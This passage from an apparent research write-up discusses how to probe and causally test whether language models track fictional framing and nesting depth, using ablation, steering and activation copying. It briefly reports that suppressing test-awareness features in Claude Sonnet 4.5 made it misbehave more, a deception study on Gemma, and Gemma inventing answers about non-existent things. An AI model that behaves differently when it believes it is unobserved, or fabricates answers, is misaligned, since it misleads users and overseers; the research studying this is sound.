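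Researchers should also test probes on a depth left out of training, for example by training on depths 0 to 2 and testing on depth 3. This may be difficult, since the depth probe in the tree study by Dawes and colleagues transferred poorly to deeper trees. Their probe for the distance between two nodes still worked well on those trees. They think distance may be easier because a model can infer it from the two nodes' relative positions, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root. A fiction study could include a similar relative measure, such as whether the text has moved into or out of a frame between two sentences.

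Artificial texts can't show that a probe works on published fiction. Reiter and Gius's *Annotations of Narrative Levels* provides a possible check, a collection of texts in which two annotators each marked the narrative levels. *A Shared Task for a Shared Goal*, a proposal for this kind of annotation, warns that annotators who apply a literary theory directly to texts may agree very poorly, so the collection would suit a final test better than training.

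### What four hypotheses predict

A model might represent nested frames in at least four ways.

- Presence only: the signal is the same at every depth above 0. A frame signal limited to one level, like the agreement mechanism that Lakretz and colleagues found, would behave like this.
- A graded scale of unreality: the signal grows as the content seems more remote from fact. This could happen if each new teller made the model more confident that the text is fiction. In the example below, each frame covers half of the remaining distance to 1, so the signal is 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 at depths 0 to 3.
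- A true counter: the signal rises by the same amount whenever a frame opens and falls by that amount whenever one closes.
- Separate labels: the model has one direction for "one frame deep", another for "two frames deep" and so on, with no order among them.

The table gives the results each hypothesis predicts if the activations contain no noise and the dataset contains no surface cues. The third column is the prediction at depth 3 from a regression trained only on depths 0 to 2.

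| Hypothesis | R² on depths 1–3 | Classifier accuracy on depths 1–3 | Prediction at unseen depth 3 | Effect of implausible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence only | 0 | 33% | 1.5 | none |
| Graded unreality | 0.96 | 100% | 2.2 | higher score |
| True counter | 1 | 100% | 3 | none |
| Separate labels | 1 | 100% | 1 | none |

The graded scale of unreality would pass the first test almost perfectly, so researchers also need to vary plausibility at each depth. Filling the empty harbour with dragons should raise the score if the probe tracks unreality, but not if it counts depth. On the graded scale, a realistic story within a story might even score lower than a single story about dragons. A higher score for three stories told in sequence than for one story alone would suggest that the probe is counting the frames opened so far, since none of the four hypotheses predicts that result.

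If a model represents each depth with a separate label, a linear regression trained on all the depths can still fit them by giving the direction for depth 1 a weight of 1, the direction for depth 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A high R² therefore can't distinguish separate labels from a counter. But the regression can't predict a depth that was absent from training. If the directions are perpendicular and equally long, a regression trained on depths 0 to 2 has no weight for the depth 3 direction. For a text of depth 3 it would predict 1, the average depth in its training data, which is lower than its prediction for a text of depth 2.

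A linear regression can also fail to detect separate labels for each depth when the model represents them in too few dimensions. For example, the average activations for the four depths might form a square, with depth 0 at (1, 0), depth 1 at (−1, 0), depth 2 at (0, 1) and depth 3 at (0, −1). The best linear regression predicts 1, 2, 1 and 2 for these points and explains only 20% of the variance in depth, even though the four points are separate.

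Multinomial logistic regression would detect this code. It learns a separate set of weights for each depth and chooses the depth with the highest score. On the square, the weights for each depth can point to that depth's corner, so all four answers are correct. Conneau and colleagues treated parse depth as eight classes in this way, and Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes, one for each possible number of characters. This kind of probe can't predict a depth that was absent from its training data, so researchers have to test it on new wordings and frame types rather than on new depths.

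A real signal may fall between a counter and separate labels, as the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. Despite the R² of 0.985, Gurnee and colleagues found that the counts lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average activations for the 150 counts. Ten features cover overlapping parts of the curve, with one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another at roughly 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a separate dimension for every count would be inefficient, while a single dimension would not keep the counts distinct enough. With only four depths, separate dimensions would use little of a model's capacity, so separate labels seem more plausible for nested frames than for characters.

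Comparing average activations could help here without a trained probe. If μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are the averages at depths 1, 2 and 3, the steps between them are μ₂ − μ₁ and μ₃ − μ₂. If the model represents depth as a counter, both steps have the same direction and length, so their cosine is 1. If it uses a graded scale, the cosine is also 1, but the second step is shorter. If it uses perpendicular labels of equal length, the cosine is −0.5. A gentle curve would give a positive cosine below 1.

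If a model represents only the presence of fiction, there should be no steps between the averages. However, noise in the averages could easily be mistaken for separate labels. Because μ₂ appears in both steps with opposite signs, random errors of equal size in the three averages would also give a cosine of about −0.5. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by computing μ₂ twice from different texts and using one version in each step. Noise alone then gives a cosine of about 0, while separate labels still give about −0.5.

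The test on an unseen depth also needs cautious interpretation. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a readout from a trained network worked well outside the range of its training data, but so did a readout from an untrained network once that network was wide enough. Success at depth 3 would therefore be more convincing if the same probe failed on an untrained copy of the language model. Failure at depth 3 wouldn't rule out a depth signal, because the model could encode every depth accurately along a curve, and a straight-line prediction could then miss the unseen depth.

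## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe could pass all of these tests by reading information that has no effect on what the model writes. A model needs many separate cues about tense, speakers and style to predict the words of a novel. A probe can combine these cues into a fiction score even if no later layer of the model does. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to find out whether the model uses the score.

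### Removing, adding and copying

One method is to remove the probe's direction. For a probe with weights w, the new activation is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

This makes w·h′ equal to 0 for every passage, so the probe can no longer tell passages apart. Other directions may still carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a new probe on the changed activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted words correctly from its last layer.

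| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct before | Words correct after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which would score about 59%, yet removing information about these boundaries slightly improved BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt BERT's performance.

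Removing hundreds of directions also destroys unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical relations. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%. The paper then tested a method that removes only 41 directions, calculated from the average activation of each class. This lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. Presence has only two classes, so this method would remove a single direction, the difference between their means.

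A second method, steering, replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Lepori and colleagues steered with their vectors for impossible events. Both methods can push activations outside their normal range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines this problem by treating each removal as a dose.

A third method copies activations between matched texts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the text "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "linguist", and a second version with "actor" in place of "linguist". Researchers run the model on both, then replace one activation in the "actor" run with the corresponding one from the "linguist" run. If the model now outputs "linguist", the copied activation carried the information that determined the answer. Barez and colleagues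 explain that copying tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas removing it tests whether the behaviour requires it.

### Perfect detection of invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared detection with steering in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. They measured the difference between the two sets in six ways.

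| What they read | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | layer 5 onwards | AUROC 1.000 |
| Output of one attention head | layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Uncertainty among the five likeliest next tokens | layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One neuron | layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One sparse autoencoder feature | layer 22 | active on 88% of invented names and no real ones |
| Length of the name's input vector | before layer 1 | 83% accuracy |

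The last row shows that part of the distinction is available before the model does any computation, probably because invented names consist of unusual fragments.

Gemma nevertheless made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things. Galeone and colleagues tried to make it refuse more often by changing its activations.

- Adding the difference-in-means direction made it refuse less often.
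- Amplifying the sparse autoencoder feature up to 50 times didn't change refusals.
- Removing the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated real from invented names had no effect either.
- A direction built from the model's output weights worked partly. It favoured cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", and adding it in layers 20 to 25 reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

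The method can work for other behaviours. A similar direction always stopped Gemma from wrapping its JSON output in code fences, while none of 100 random directions did.

Galeone and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the direction for cautious words with one for refusal words such as "cannot". The cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83°, and three other models gave values up to 0.20. They treat this small positive value as a stable property of language models, but it could result from their choice of words. Both word lists have "I" on the positive side and "The" on the negative side, but they have "It" on opposite sides. If the vectors for all the words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The difference-in-means direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, so the directions do seem nearly unrelated.

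Their second explanation is that other information dominates the output. At layer 25, the model's most likely next token after the Norlandia question was "Nor", the start of the name, with a probability of about 99%. Removing the detection direction barely changed that probability.

They also rotated the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora. Only one of 55 real questions became a false positive. But in an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the original direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question, so the rotation may have contributed very little.

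### Why failed steering doesn't prove disuse

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a very different result on the same model, Gemma 2 2B. It found a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on names the model can't recall facts about. Adding the feature's direction made the model refuse almost all questions about unknown films, cities, songs and players. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write to this direction greatly reduced refusals. So Gemma does seem to use a signal for unfamiliar names, even though Galeone and colleagues failed to control the model with their detectors.

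The results may differ because the researchers intervened in different places and at different strengths. Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations at the name and the end of the question, using a vector about twice as long as the activation. They found that the feature weakens the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. Those heads may have already retrieved the facts by layers 20 to 25, where Galeone and colleagues added their directions. A vector as large as the one Ferrando and colleagues used might also disrupt the model in other ways, so the effect of removal is the better evidence.

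Later layers can also make up for what was removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

A probe's direction may also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They removed small sets of sparse autoencoder features while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on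 half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12% against 9%.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) limited probes to directions that strongly affect the output. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially. A researcher whose fiction probe fails to steer the model could therefore try restricting the probe in the same way.

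### Invention, unfamiliarity and fiction

Whether a name is real or invented is only loosely related to whether the text is fiction. "What is the capital of Norlandia?" presents Norlandia as real, so there is no fictional frame and the depth is 0. The detectors probably measured familiarity, since the attention head also separated common real names from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Familiarity doesn't show whether something is real, because the fictional Sherlock Holmes is well known and the real country of Nauru is obscure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing invented things separately from well-known fictional ones and pairing each with a real thing of the same type, such as a mineral with a mineral. But a story like Oren's needs no unfamiliar names. The failed steering shows that a perfect probe can be a poor guide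 to controlling the model, but we can't tell from it whether a fiction probe would fail too.

Earlier work had found a similar gap in models' answers. For *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and answer one another's. The models chose the intended answer 54% of the time, and 86% when the question was based on a paragraph the question-writing model had invented first, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked directly, models could often identify such a paragraph as describing no real concept, but they were much less likely to choose "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist" when it was one of the options. The direct question included the whole paragraph, however, which may have made the invention easier to spot.

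*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a larger study, supports the general finding but isn't an exact replication. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Six open models treated them as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 3% and 35% for invented terms, but about 29% on both questions for invented names of events, works and places, so the gap isn't universal.

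These answers alone can't show that a model ignores information it already has, because asking whether something exists may prompt a check that the model doesn't otherwise make. To rule this out, researchers have to measure and change the signal while the model does the ordinary task.

### Moving the presence signal

The closest evidence that a model uses something like a presence signal comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing features for "fake or suspicious content" and similar concepts made the model mention being tested much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. A test for fiction would need to keep the text the same and change only whether it appears to be fiction.

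The ferry sentence from the matched set would work: "The ferry left at noon with forty people aboard." It follows either "All of this story is invented" or "None of this story is invented". A researcher takes a presence direction v of length 1, trained on other lead-ins, and moves the activation after the fictional lead-in to the factual average m along that direction:

h′ = h + (m − v·h) v

The opposite change makes the factual version score as fictional on the probe. Setting the score to a normal value avoids choosing an arbitrary size for the change. The change should cover several layers and all tokens from the ferry sentence onwards. Later tokens can still attend to the lead-in and recover its meaning, so a second version should change the lead-in's activations too.

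The researcher then asks the model, "Should the harbour office include these forty people in its passenger figures?" The answer should be yes for a claim and no for a story event. Half the questions should say "leave out" instead of "include", so that the direction can't pass the test just by making one word more likely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers a simpler measure, the probability of "real" rather than "fictional" after the words "It is". That measure is less convincing on its own because the direction might make the word "fictional" more likely without changing how the model treats the sentence.

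The result is the share of the original gap that the change closes. Suppose the model's probability of answering that the office should count the passengers is 0.9 after the factual lead-in and 0.2 after the fictional one. If moving the signal raises the second probability to 0.55, it has closed half of the gap. The test is uninformative if the unmodified model gives similar answers in both versions.

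Three controls are needed:

- Random directions that move the activation by the same distance. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses random directions perpendicular to the probe's. Directions made from shuffled fiction labels are a harder comparison, because they are more likely to lie where activations normally vary.
- A length direction, the average activation of long passages minus that of short ones with the same status, rescaled to the same distance. If it closes as much of the gap, the effect isn't specific to presence.
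- Unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and subject-verb agreement, where accuracy should stay the same. The model should also still answer "forty" when asked how many people were aboard.

Researchers should repeat the test later in a conversation, since Lampinen and colleagues found a steering direction whose effect reversed between turns.

### Copying depth into another text

For depth, the behaviour to measure is where the model returns when a story ends. These two texts have the same number of words and the same last ten words:

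- Depth 3: "Nora told a story about Dan. Dan told a story about Ruth. Ruth told a story about a port. The harbour was empty."
- Depth 1: "Mara told a story about Ivo. Mara told a story about Lena. Mara told a story about a port. The harbour was empty."

Both texts continue with "There the story ended, and its teller sat down. The teller was". The correct name is Ruth in the depth-3 text, which returns to depth 2, and Mara in the depth-1 text, which returns to plain assertion. The researcher copies the activation at the full stop after "empty" from the depth-3 text into the depth-1 text.

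If the answer is still "Mara", the copied activation didn't change the level the model returns to. "Ruth" would mean that the activation carried the teller's name, which is little evidence about depth. "Lena" is harder to interpret. The activation may have made the model represent a deeper level of nesting and name a teller from that level, or it may only have disrupted the model's processing.

The reverse copy separates these explanations better because the depth-3 text contains every level. If a depth-1 activation makes the model return straight to Nora, the model has probably used the depth. An answer of "Mara" would again mean that it had copied a name, and "Ruth" would mean that nothing had changed.

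A measure without names would also help. After the harbour sentence, the researcher adds three fixed sentences and records the probability of each.

| Activation copied from | "That story ended." | "The story around it ended too." | "So did the story around that one." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another depth-1 text | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| A depth-2 text | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| A depth-3 text | fits | fits | fits |

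If the model uses a depth counter, the second sentence should become more likely after a copy from depth 2 or 3, and the third only after a copy from depth 3. A signal that marks only the presence of fiction would not change the likelihood of either sentence.

The copy from another depth-1 text shows how much of any effect comes from copying itself. For the random control, the researcher adds a random vector with the same norm as the difference between the two original activations. For the length control, the copied activation comes from a much longer depth-1 text, and a separate run moves the activation by the same distance along the length direction. The model should still give the same answers to questions about the harbour and to simple sums. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) sets a useful standard by requiring a copied activation to change the decision where the relevant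 constraint applies and leave it nearly unchanged where the constraint is absent.

A whole activation contains much more than depth, so if copying it works, the researcher should then copy only its score on the depth probe, using the formula from the presence test with the source text's score as m. Success would show that the model uses what the probe reads. If only copying the whole activation works, the model uses something else in it, or depth occupies more than one direction.

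The researcher should also try other tokens and layers before accepting a negative result. In the example with the linguist and the actor, copying worked at the subject in earlier layers and at the final token in later ones. The result can also depend on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) copied activations between rhyming couplets in Qwen3 models to change which rhyme they produced. The effect was near zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters but clear from 4 billion upwards, so a failure in a small model wouldn't rule out a depth signal in a larger one.
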